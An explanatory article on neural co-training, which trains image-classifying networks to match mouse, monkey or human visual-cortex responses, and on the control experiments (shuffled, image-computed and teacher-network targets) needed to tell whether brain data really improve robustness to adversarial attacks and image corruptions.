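# Controls for testing whether brain data makes vision networks more robust

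## Training vision networks on brain recordings

Neural co-training is a machine-learning method that trains a network to do an ordinary task and match the responses of a biological brain at the same time. The task is usually image classification, in which the network names the object in a picture. The brain responses come from recordings of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, in mice, monkeys or people looking at pictures. Researchers took up the method around 2019, largely in the hope of making classifiers harder to fool. They disagree about why it helps in the cases where it does.

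Most of the networks in this work are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns those into a class. Training adjusts the network's internal weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Co-training adds a second term to that loss.

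### Adversarial perturbations and common corruptions

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give the wrong answer and usually too faint for a person to notice. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the standard definition. For an image $x$ whose correct class is $c^*$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ with

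$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon ,$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$, and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Under the $L_\infty$ norm the budget caps the change to any single pixel value. Under the $L_2$ norm it caps the overall length of the change. For CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the most common budget is 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

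Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such $\delta$ exists. Researchers can't check every possible $\delta$, so they run several strong attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly under every attack. Published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

Ordinary training gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. One standard network tested by Salvatore and colleagues classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. The best-established remedy is adversarial training, which mixes attacked images into the training set. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers trained this way. The strongest correctly classified 79.7% of clean images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs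 in 1,000 classes, and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at a budget of 4/255. Adversarial training therefore helps, but Salvatore and colleagues still judge such networks to be far less robust than human vision.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's gradients, which show how the loss changes as each pixel changes. The simplest one, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step in the most damaging direction:

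$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, c^*)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times at a smaller size and is a much stronger attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model or use a perturbation computed on another model. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) point out in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that perturbations built on one network generally fool others, even very different ones.

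Common corruptions involve no attacker. They are the ordinary damage that images suffer from poor light, a shaking camera, fog or file compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the benchmark that most later work uses or adapts, with 15 corruption types drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, each at five levels of severity. Their definitions make the contrast with adversarial robustness plain. Corruption robustness is an average over a set $C$ of corruptions, while adversarial robustness is a minimum over all small perturbations:

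$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \qquad\text{against}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $b$ is the budget. A network can do well on the average but badly on the minimum, because one bad direction among thousands barely changes the average.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much closer the nearest error should be than a typical noisy image in a simple case, a linear classifier whose input has Gaussian noise (independent random jitter on every pixel value) with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. If the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx 0.23$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A typical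 noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, is about 5.54 away. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though the classifier classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly. The paper's measurements of real networks came close to this linear prediction.

Robustness to noise and robustness to small attacks should therefore rise together, and in the experiments of Ford and colleagues they mostly did. But the link does not extend to every corruption. On the most severe loss of contrast, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 55.3%, while the ordinarily trained one scored 85.7%. Laugros and colleagues tested a wider set of perturbations, including rotations and blocked-out patches, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The two positions are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because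 the geometric argument concerns additive noise and has little bearing on fog or rotation.

Gaussian noise is one of the 15 common corruptions, but some of the brain-data literature lists it among black-box attacks. A claim that brain data "improves robustness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which perturbation was used.

### Regularization

Regularization is any addition to training that steers a network away from solutions that fit the training images but work poorly elsewhere. The everyday example is weight decay. A network with millions of weights can fit the same images in a great many ways, some of which depend on large weights that react sharply to small details. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights,

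$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k^2 ,$$

so that training settles on a solution with smaller weights unless large ones earn their keep. The penalty contains no information about images, let alone about brains, and often helps anyway.

A brain-matching term likewise adds a constant times a penalty to the task loss. The penalty is intended to supply brain-specific content, but some of its effect may come simply from adding a penalty. Below, "generic regularization" means any benefit of an added training constraint that does not depend on brain-specific content. In these experiments, both the baseline and brain-trained networks often already use weight decay, so an "unregularized" baseline usually means one without the brain term.

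### What researchers record

Researchers usually record from mouse neurons with two-photon calcium imaging. The neurons carry a molecule that glows when they are active, and a laser microscope films thousands of them at once. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) recorded around 8,000 units simultaneously in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. The mice could run on a treadmill while grayscale photographs from ImageNet appeared for half a second each. Each session included 5,000 images shown once and another 100 shown ten times each.

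Monkeys' vision is much more like ours, but the electrodes used on them record fewer cells. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) recorded spike counts from 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques, using a set of 24,075 images. Other groups implant grids of electrodes, which record on the order of 100 neurons at a time. Some record from inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing tied to object recognition. More recently, *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses macaque responses to more than 22,000 object images.

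The main source of human brain data is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. It covers the whole visual system without surgery, but each block's signal combines the activity of a huge number of neurons and lags seconds behind the image.

### Why a predictor often stands in for the recordings

When a mouse sees the same photograph twice, a neuron may respond strongly one time and hardly at all the next, partly because the mouse has moved its eyes or started to run. Averaging responses over repeated showings removes much of this variation, but most images in these experiments are shown only once or a few times.

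The common solution is to fit a model, called a response predictor, to the recordings and use its outputs in their place. The predictor of Li and colleagues was a small three-layer CNN that received the image along with the animal's pupil position, pupil size and running speed. They list three advantages: the predictor's output is the same every time, its fitting was heavily constrained, so its predictions are more likely to reflect reliable visual features, and it can separate what the animal saw from what its eyes and body were doing. They tested the predictor on the repeated images, using the similarities between images obtained by averaging over repeats as the reference. Similarities from single presentations correlated with this reference at only $r = 0.39$, while those from the predictor's outputs reached $r = 0.73$.

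A predictor can also supply responses to images the animal never saw. Safarani and colleagues used theirs to generate V1 responses to every image in their classification set. But the network then trains on the output of another artificial network, and that second network may account for some of the gain.

### Three ways to put brain data into the loss

**Matching a similarity matrix.** A similarity matrix is a table that gives, for each pair of images, how alike the responses to them are. Li and colleagues take the population response $r_i$ to image $i$, subtract the average response $\bar r$ over all images, scale the result to length one, and take the dot product for each pair:

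$$e_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\|r_i - \bar r\|}, \qquad S_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j .$$

The value runs from $-1$ to $1$. They compute the same quantity from the features of the CNN and penalize the difference:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \left[\operatorname{arctanh}\big(S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij}\big) - \operatorname{arctanh}\big(S^{\text{neural}}_{ij}\big)\right]^2 .$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) write the same loss as a sum over all pairs. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so errors on very similar or very dissimilar pairs count for more. A mismatch between 0.90 and 0.95 adds about fifty times as much to the loss as one between 0.10 and 0.15. Since nobody knows in advance which CNN layer corresponds to V1, $S^{\text{CNN}}$ is a weighted average over several layers,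 and training adjusts the weights.

This loss constrains the geometry of a layer, meaning which images lie close together and which lie far apart. It doesn't require matching individual units to individual neurons, and rotating the whole feature space would not change the loss. But it is computed from every unit in the layer.

**Predicting responses through a readout.** Here the classifier and a second output branch share the early layers. The second branch, the readout, is a small set of weights that turns the features of one shared layer into a predicted response for each neuron. Safarani and colleagues attached theirs to a layer called conv-3-1 in a 19-layer network, because earlier work had found that layer best for predicting V1. Their loss is

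$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2} L_{\text{CE}}(\theta, \psi_c) + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2} L_{\text{MSE}}(\theta, \psi_n) + \log \sigma_c + \log \sigma_n .$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss and $L_{\text{MSE}}$ is the mean squared error of the predicted responses. Both depend on the shared weights $\theta$, while $\psi_c$ and $\psi_n$ belong to one branch each. Training also adjusts $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$, which balance the two tasks. The logarithms keep training from switching a task off by making its $\sigma$ very large. For a fixed error, the best $\sigma_n^2$ equals $L_{\text{MSE}}$. A target that the network predicts well therefore gets more weight than one it cannot predict, so swapping in a different target can change the weight.

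A readout constrains a layer less than the similarity loss does. If a layer has 100 equally active features and ten are enough to predict every recorded neuron, the readout can give the other 90 zero weight, and the neural loss can fall to zero whatever they do. Under the similarity loss, those 90 features dominate the comparison between images, so they have to follow the brain's geometry too. A readout can also amplify a faint feature, so a layer may achieve a low neural loss even when very little of its activity is brain-like.

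**Maximizing canonical correlation.** Canonical correlation analysis takes two descriptions of the same images, here CNN features $x$ and neural responses $y$, and looks for the weighted sums of each that correlate most strongly:

$$\rho = \frac{a^\top \Sigma_{xy}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_{xx}\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma_{yy}\, b}} ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights and the $\Sigma$ terms are covariances. Further pairs of weighted sums follow, each distinct from those before. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, used a deep version, which first passes each description through a small network of its own. With $C$ pairs (they used ten), the loss is

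$$L = (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{CE}} - \frac{\lambda}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \rho_i .$$

They argue for it by criticizing similarity matching. A monkey experiment records perhaps 100 neurons that respond to one part of the visual field, and similarity matching forces a whole CNN layer to resemble that small sample. It also lets noisy neurons count as much as reliable ones. The first objection is harder to answer than the second. The objection about noise applies to the version they set out to replace, but much less to the work of Li and colleagues, who scaled each neuron by its signal-to-noise ratio before computing any similarity.

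Canonical correlation avoids both problems because it can ignore features of the CNN as well as neurons in the brain. But the two small networks can probably produce much of the match without much change in the visual layers, particularly when the recordings cover only the 956 images that Pirlot and colleagues had. A low neural loss is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has become more like a brain.

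### The co-training hypothesis and its rival

The reasoning behind all three losses comes from *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* (Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues, 2019). Two learning systems can see identical training data and still generalize differently because of their architecture, learning rule and other built-in tendencies, which together form a system's inductive bias. Artificial networks have rather nonspecific biases and often rely on patterns that hold only in the training set, while brains routinely cope with drastic changes in their input. Sinz and colleagues proposed that neuroscience could supply better biases by constraining a network's representations. The neural co-training hypothesis, a specific version of this idea that Safarani and colleagues credit to them, is that a network trained to perform a task and predict brain responses at the same time will acquire some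 of the brain's useful biases and generalize better to images unlike those it trained on.

The hypothesis holds only if the recorded responses reflect whatever makes biological vision robust, a few hundred or a few thousand neurons are enough to convey it, and the loss carries it into the layers that the classifier uses. The first condition is open to doubt for V1. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, argue that V1 responds to simple edges and bars and is therefore highly sensitive to slight changes in the image, which a robust network should ignore. Robustness may arise later in the visual system, or from the combined activity of several areas.

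Another possible explanation for the improved robustness is that almost any extra target would have helped. A second loss term moves the shared layers away from the solution that classification alone would reach. This may discourage fragile features or act like noise added during training, and either effect could occur with targets unrelated to vision.

That reading has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the target need not carry any information about individual images, and numbers assigned to them at random would suffice. In the weak form, the target must carry accurate information about each image, but a calculation on the pixels or the features of another network could supply it as well as a brain could. Evidence against the strong form does not rule out the weak form. The co-training hypothesis requires a brain-data effect, which is the part of the robustness gain that disappears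 when a matched target from a source other than a brain replaces the recordings.

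## Choosing which controls to run

To rule out both the strong and the weak form of the rival explanation, researchers have to answer two questions:

1. Must the target carry information about each image?
2. If so, must that information come from a brain?

A shuffled control can test only whether the gain in robustness depends on the target's information about the images. The experimenter keeps the brain responses but reassigns them to images at random, so the response to a dog may accompany a picture of a truck. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses this kind of control with language models and fMRI. The control's main advantage, according to the paper, is that the conditions differ only in the pairing between stimuli and scans. But shuffling removes all the target's information about the images, including facts available without brain data, such as which images are mostly dark.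 If a network became more robust by matching pixel brightness, without any brain data, shuffling the brightness values would presumably remove that gain too.

Safarani and colleagues found that shuffled neural responses gave no benefit, and took this to suggest that the original data had caused the improvement. Their comparison shows that pairing each image with its own response mattered, but a target calculated from each image's pixels would also be correctly paired. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, sets a stricter rule for language models trained to match fMRI, and credits the brain only if the real responses beat both shuffled responses and random noise. Neither control carries information about individual stimuli, so a target could pass this test without showing that the information had to come from a brain.

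### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that any added loss term helps, whatever its target. Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Improved object recognition using neural networks* by asking whether an arbitrary similarity matrix would work as well as one from monkey V1.

The extra images may also help. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the regularized network processed 5,000 ImageNet photographs for the matching step, while the unregularized network saw only CIFAR-10 pictures. Early layers could benefit from more varied images even if the paired neural responses were useless. The matching step also roughly doubled the training time. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, warn that shuffled targets sometimes reproduce much of the reported benefit, and argue that a gain from neural data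 must remain when the control uses the same amount of compute.

Other rival explanations concern the statistics of the brain responses. Training a network to match widely spread responses may make its own features vary more from image to image. Federer and colleagues saw this increase in the layer they matched, but it can't fully explain their accuracy gains, because the variance kept rising at matching strengths where accuracy had begun to fall.

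The average similarity between images is easier to overlook. If the numbers in a target are independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then the cosine similarity between the long response vectors of two unrelated images is roughly

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This comes to 0.5 when the mean equals the standard deviation. It comes to 0.99 when the mean is ten times the standard deviation, and the loss then pushes the network to represent almost all images alike. Two random targets can therefore have very different effects even though neither contains any information about images. Subtracting the average response first, as Li and colleagues do, largely removes this problem.

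In the remaining rival explanations, image information matters but need not come from a brain. A V1 target may be an indirect measure of low-level image structure, such as edges and contrast. Attias and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between image similarities computed from pixels and those computed from predicted V1 responses.

The response predictor is another possible source of the robustness. Li and colleagues fitted theirs with heavy regularization, which probably makes its outputs change smoothly as the image changes. A classifier that learns to match those outputs may pick up the smoothness, which would then come mostly from the fitting rather than from the mouse. Finally, networks often improve when they learn from the features of a stronger network, and brain data may be just one of many training signals that help in this way.

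### What each control can show

Each control keeps some of these ingredients and removes others.

| Control | Preserves | Destroys | If it matches the brain-trained gain | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | Task, architecture and classification images | The matching term and its target | There is no gain to explain | There is a gain of unknown origin |
| Extra images only | Exposure to the images used for matching | The brain target | Seeing more images is enough | The target or its loss term contributes something |
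| Shuffled | Real response values and the loss term | The link between responses and images | Image-specific information is unnecessary | Correct pairing matters, but its source remains open |
| Statistics-matched | Chosen statistics, such as mean and variance | Image information and all other statistics | Those statistics, or the loss term alone, are enough | Image information or some uncopied statistic matters |
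| Untrained network | A fixed response to each image and the predictor's architecture | Everything learned from recordings | Fitting to a brain is unnecessary | Learned content matters, whatever its source |
| Image-computed | Accurate but simple image information | Recordings and learned features | Brain data are unnecessary for this gain | This calculation is not enough, though another might be |
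| Other trained network | Rich, learned image information | Recordings | Brain data are unnecessary for this gain | This teacher is not enough, though another might be |
| Robust teacher (positive control) | The loss, the matched layer and features from a robust network | The brain as the source of robustness | The method can transfer a gain of this size | With no gain at all, the method or the test may be at fault |

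An extra-images control is hard to build because training on the images requires an objective, which has effects of its own. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) faced the same problem with speech in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, and continued a model's original self-supervised training on the audio their participants had heard, without using the fMRI data. Safarani and colleagues avoided the problem by predicting V1 responses to the classification images themselves, so all their networks saw the same pictures. Comparing brain-trained networks with shuffled ones doesn't require this control either, since both see the extra images. The control becomes useful when the shuffled network also improves and researchers want to know why.

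The untrained-network control is easy to misinterpret. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on predicted human fMRI responses. To rule out the added loss term alone as the cause of any improvement, they also trained a classifier on the outputs of a predictor with random weights. But such a predictor still gives each image a fixed response and tends to give similar images similar responses. If this control had improved robustness, the image information in its targets could have been the reason. It did not improve robustness in their experiment, so this ambiguity did not affect their conclusion.

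Random weights also don't reproduce the smoothing that comes from fitting a predictor. A stricter control would fit the same predictor, with the same regularization, to pixel measurements or another network's features instead of the recordings, then train the classifier on the predictor's outputs. This would put the brain target and its substitute through the same processing.

Safarani and colleagues built the most informative positive control. They trained a classifier on an equal mix of clean and corrupted images, froze its layers up to the one they used for matching, and retrained the rest on clean images alone. They then used this network as the teacher for a co-trained network that never saw a corrupted image. The student was almost as robust as its teacher on most corruptions, so the method can transfer robustness when the target contains it. However, they produced the teacher's responses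 by fitting a readout to V1 recordings. The control therefore tests the method well, but it can't show whether a target without brain data would have worked equally well.

Rahbar calls a positive control the natural next step after finding that fMRI targets gave no detectable improvement in grammar. Without one, it's hard to know how large an effect would have to be for the experiment to detect it.

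Few experiments need every control in the table. To show that correct pairing matters, researchers need an unregularized network and one regularized with shuffled pairings. To claim that brain data are necessary, they need the strongest non-brain targets they can build, preferably including one computed from the images and one taken from another trained network. A single successful substitute is enough to show that a particular gain didn't require brain data. If a substitute fails, others could still succeed, so a brain-trained network that beats one trained on a pixel target might still do worse than one trained on a better computed target that nobody has tried.

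### The share of gain reproduced

A control may produce some of the gain without producing all of it. The share of gain reproduced expresses how much:

$$s = \frac{R_{\text{control}} - R_{\text{none}}}{R_{\text{brain}} - R_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $R$ is any robustness score for which higher is better, and "none" refers to the network trained without the extra loss. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) used electrical recordings from the human scalp and defines gain the same way, as the co-trained network's accuracy under attack minus the baseline's. The share is 0 if the control gave no benefit and 1 if it gave as much benefit as the brain data. It is negative if the control made the network less robust, and greater than 1 if the control gave more benefit than the brain data.

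When the control is a matched target from a non-brain source, the difference $R_{\text{brain}} - R_{\text{control}}$ estimates the brain-data effect. With a shuffled control, the difference also includes the benefit of image information that another source could have supplied, so it tends to overstate the effect.

For example, Li and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that would fool each network and took the median over 1,000 images. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the median was 0.0025 without regularization, 0.0030 with the shuffled target and 0.0034 with the neural one. The gain from the shuffled target was therefore 0.0005/0.0009, or about 56%, of the gain from the neural one.

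Dividing the raw scores would have given 88%, which is misleading because the unregularized network already achieves most of each score. Rahbar also divides raw scores in reporting that broken targets recovered 83–92% of a model's similarity to fMRI. For the smallest model, the similarity was 0.095 without alignment, 0.31 with shuffled responses and 0.337 with the real ones. The shuffled target therefore recovered 92% of the score but just under 90% of the gain, and these figures are close only because the score without alignment was so low.

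The share becomes unstable when the brain-trained gain is small. Under the $L_2$ norm, Li and colleagues' three medians were 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13, which puts the share at 50%. Because these medians are rounded to two decimal places, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, even before counting the variation between training runs. On SimBA, a black-box attack that alters an image in small steps, Attias and colleagues found that neither the V1 target nor their pixel target helped. The denominator is then close to zero, so the share has no useful meaning. When a study tests several attack strengths, averaging the gains before dividing is safer, because a single strength with almost no brain-trained gain could otherwise dominate the result.

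Ceilings cause the opposite problem, a stable share that makes the control look too good. Suppose all the networks classify 90% of clean images correctly. Under faint noise, the unregularized network might score 88%, the control 89.8% and the brain-trained network 90%, for a share of 90%. Under heavier noise, they might score 20%, 30% and 50%, for a share of 33%. The faint noise left the brain-trained network almost no room to do better. The architecture may also impose a lower ceiling, since co-training directly changes only the layers that both tasks use. A robust teacher confined to those layers gives some idea of how much improvement is possible.

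The share also depends on the score used. Guo and colleagues subtract raw accuracies, while Shao and colleagues first divide each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. Dividing favors a network that has lost clean accuracy, so the two methods can give different shares for the same networks.

Shares from different controls overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. A shuffled target and an image-computed one both add a loss term, and each share includes the effect of that term. If their shares were 50% and 90%, the 40-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of what image information adds, provided the two targets were otherwise alike.

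### Why equal gains can have different causes

If a substitute reproduces the whole gain on a given test, brain data were unnecessary for that gain. The two targets may still have worked in different ways. One network might become robust by ignoring fine detail and the other by relying more on object outlines, yet both could reach the same accuracy under attack.

Shao and colleagues provide a partial example. They trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay and compared them with networks trained on fMRI. Some networks from each group were about equally smooth, meaning that their loss was similarly sensitive to changes in the image. But the fMRI-trained networks relied more on shape, represented images differently and did better against attacks made for an ordinary network. The attack test partly favors the fMRI-trained networks, because the weight-decay networks were more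 similar to the ordinary network and so more likely to be fooled by the same attacks. Even so, the differences suggest that measuring smoothness alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

A substitute may also share the property that makes the brain target useful. Li and colleagues took their VGG control from the layer that earlier research had found most similar to V1. If that target had improved robustness as much as the neural one, training would not have needed recordings, but V1-like features might still have caused the gain.

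Training one network on both targets would help separate these possibilities. If the combined gain clearly exceeded the gain from either target alone at its best matching strength, the targets would probably be improving robustness in different ways. If it did not, they might share a mechanism, or the network might have reached its ceiling. The ceiling would be a less likely explanation if training with a robust teacher made the same network even more robust.

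## Shuffling brain responses across images

Using shuffled brain responses as the target produced about half of the gain in adversarial robustness in the mouse experiment of Li and colleagues, but none of the gain against common corruptions in the monkey experiment of Safarani and colleagues. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because researchers shuffle in several ways and how strongly the same shuffle affects a network can depend on the loss.

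### What each kind of shuffle leaves intact

The simplest procedure is to take the responses of all neurons to one image and assign them, as a block, to another image picked at random. Federer et al. and Pirlot et al. both shuffled this way. Every neuron keeps its distribution of firing rates, and neurons that tended to fire together still do. The similarity matrix keeps its clusters of similar responses, but those clusters now contain the wrong images.

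Shuffling each neuron's responses separately also destroys the correlations between neurons, because one neuron's response to a dog may now be paired with another neuron's response to a truck. If $N$ unrelated neurons have equal variance and the experimenter has subtracted their average responses, the similarity between two response vectors typically differs from zero by only about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.011 for 8,000 neurons. A similarity target is then nearly zero for every pair of images.

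An experimenter can also scramble the entries of the similarity matrix instead of the responses. This keeps the same values but makes them inconsistent with each other. For example, if images A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a similarity of at least 0.62. A scrambled matrix violates many constraints like this one, so no set of responses could produce it, and the matching loss can't reach zero however long training lasts.

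| What the experimenter shuffles | Each neuron's distribution | Correlations between neurons | Spread of similarity values | Consistent geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response vectors | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Each neuron separately | Kept | Lost | Shrinks toward zero | Kept |
| Entries of the similarity matrix | Not applicable | Not applicable | Kept | Lost |

All of these procedures remove coarse information, such as an image's category, along with fine detail. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) describes the resulting ambiguity in a related setting, training models to infer what a person saw from brain scans. One of its controls paired images of a concept with responses to images that lacked the concept. The paper notes that the remaining advantage of correct pairing could come from information about broad categories or about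 each specific image.

Shuffling only among images of the same category would separate these possibilities. Safarani and colleagues had 200 categories with 500 training images each, so an unrestricted shuffle would give an image a response from its own category only about 1 time in 200. The choice of shuffle probably matters little for V1, which responds mainly to local features such as edges, but it would matter more for a brain area that responds to whole objects.

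### Shuffling once or at every step

An experimenter can shuffle once before training or draw a new shuffle at every step. With a single shuffle, each image always has the same wrong target, and the network can memorize these pairings. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit completely random labels perfectly. The labels stayed the same on every pass through the data, so the networks began to fit them after several passes. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) shows the usual sign of such memorization in a network that predicts people's mental rotation scores from brain scans. When the experimenters permuted the scores, the loss kept falling on the training subjects but rose on new ones.

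Memorizing random targets can also change a network in useful ways. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks first on random labels and then on a second task. These networks learned the second task faster than networks trained from scratch. Their weights had aligned with the main directions in which the images vary during the first stage of training. Training on shuffled brain responses might have a similar effect on the layers shared with the classifier.

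If the responses are reshuffled at every training step, the network has no fixed pairings to memorize and can learn only average responses. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a convenient way to do this by shuffling the images before they enter the response predictor during training. Reshuffling tests more cleanly whether image information matters, but a fixed shuffle is closer to the brain-trained condition, in which each image also keeps the same target throughout. Running both would show how much of a shuffled network's gain depends on memorization.

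### What a shuffled target teaches in similarity matching

Suppose the network can't memorize the shuffled target. Write $z_{ij} = \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij})$ for the network's own transformed similarity between images $i$ and $j$, and $T$ for the shuffled value that it has to match. Since $T$ has nothing to do with the images, the expected loss for the pair is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_{ij} - \operatorname{arctanh} T)^2\big] = (z_{ij} - m)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{arctanh} T), \qquad m = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{arctanh} T].$$

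The network can't reduce the variance term, only the first term, which is smallest when $z_{ij} = m$. Since $m$ is the same for every pair, the network does best by making all pairs of different images equally similar, at roughly the average similarity in the target.

In the method of Li and colleagues that average is close to zero. They subtract the mean response before computing similarities, so the vectors $e_i$ point in all directions and nearly cancel when added up. If they cancelled exactly, then for $n$ images

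$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i e_i\Big\|^2 = n + \sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij},$$

and the average similarity between different images would be $-1/(n-1)$, or $-0.0002$ for 5,000 images. The shuffled target therefore pushes the network to represent every pair of images as unrelated. Attias and colleagues describe the same effect in their own pixel-based target, where values of zero push the representations of dissimilar images toward right angles.

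Bringing the similarities between all images near zero constrains the network. If a layer's features vary equally in $D$ independent directions, the similarity between two random images is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$ in size, which is 0.5 for four directions and 0.1 for a hundred. To reduce the similarities, the layer has to use more directions and spread the images among them.

Spreading images apart may make a classifier harder to fool, but this is less certain. An attack succeeds when it moves an image's features far enough that later layers assign them to another class. Greater distances between images should make this harder, unless the layer also becomes more sensitive to small pixel changes by the same factor. That could happen, because a layer can use more directions by amplifying faint details it previously ignored.

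### What a shuffled target teaches through a readout

With a readout, the network predicts the response of neuron $k$ as $\hat y_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ holds the features of the shared layer, $w_k$ is the neuron's set of readout weights and $b_k$ is a constant. Let $\mu_k$ be the neuron's mean response. For shuffled responses $y_k$, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y_k - y_k)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y_k - \mu_k)^2\big] + \operatorname{Var}(y_k).$$

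After shuffling, the best prediction for every image is the neuron's mean response. The readout can produce this without the shared layers by setting $w_k = 0$ and $b_k = \mu_k$. This holds whether the experimenter shuffles whole response vectors or each neuron separately, because both preserve each neuron's mean.

Once the readout weights shrink, the shared layers stop receiving instructions from the neural loss. The training signal that reaches them for one image is

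$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2} \sum_k (\hat y_k - y_k)\, w_k ,$$

and it vanishes as the $w_k$ go to zero, even though the prediction errors stay large. The similarity loss has no such way out. It compares the features themselves with the target, so the features have to change.

The factor $1/\sigma_n^2$ weakens the shuffled signal further because it gives less weight to a target that the network predicts badly. Safarani and colleagues took this weighting method from *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017). The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) lists automatically lowering the weight of tasks with noisy targets as an advantage of the method, but this is a drawback for a control. If the network can explain 90% of the variance in the real responses but none in the shuffled ones,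 the real target gets ten times the weight. The shuffled network then differs from the brain-trained one in the strength of the extra loss as well as in how responses are paired with images.

With a fixed shuffle, the network can start to memorize the wrong pairings. If it does, the readout weights no longer have to shrink to zero, and the error falls. The lower error raises the weight of the neural loss, which encourages more memorization.

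### Mouse V1 and similarity matching

Li and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, to classify grayscale CIFAR-10 pictures while also matching how similarly mouse V1 responds to different images. They fitted a model to predict the responses in each scan of about 8,000 units. The training target was the matrix of predicted similarities among the 5,000 photographs shown once, averaged over eight scans. Averaging was reasonable because the matrices differed less between scans, including scans of different mice, than between repeated showings of the same image.

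The first test was Gaussian noise. At the highest noise level the unregularized network classified about 20% of images correctly, and the network trained on predicted mouse responses about 50%. Li and colleagues ran three comparisons with other targets:

- A shuffled version of the mouse similarity matrix.
- Similarities computed from the V1-like layer of VGG19, a network already trained on ImageNet.
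- Similarities computed from the raw recordings instead of the predicted responses.

The shuffled and VGG targets both made the network more robust to noise, but less than the predicted mouse responses did. The shuffled target was also less effective than the predicted mouse responses when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100.

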